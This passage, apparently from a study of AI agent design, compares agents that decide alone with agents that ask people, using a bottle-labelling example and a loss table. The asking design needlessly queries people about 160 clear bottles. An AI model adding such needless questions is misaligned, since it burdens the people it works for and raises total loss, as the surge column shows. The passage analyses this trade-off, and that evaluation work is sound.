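- **Performance under a surge:** all of these measures again when many agents ask at once

These measures can favor different designs. Suppose a laboratory's robots handle 1,000 bottles, 100 of which have unclear labels. One design takes a second look at the unclear labels, decides alone, and misreads 20 of them. The other asks a person about 80 of the unclear bottles and, needlessly, 160 of the clear ones, and follows every answer. It decides alone on the remaining 20 unclear bottles and misreads four. People answer wrongly 5% of the time on a normal day and 10% when they have to hurry. Each question carries a penalty of 3.

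| Measure | Decides alone | Asks, normal day | Asks, during a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| All errors | 20 | 16 | 28 |
| Questions | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Loss if each error costs 100 | 2,000 | 2,320 | 3,520 |
| Loss if each error costs 1,000 | 20,000 | 16,720 | 28,720 |

Asking leads to fewer silent errors in every case, but it reduces the total loss only when the day is normal and each error causes a large loss. During a surge, asking increases the total loss, even without counting the loss from waiting. Agents that ask would do better on a test that counted only errors on normal days, no matter how much loss an error causes or how often surges occur.
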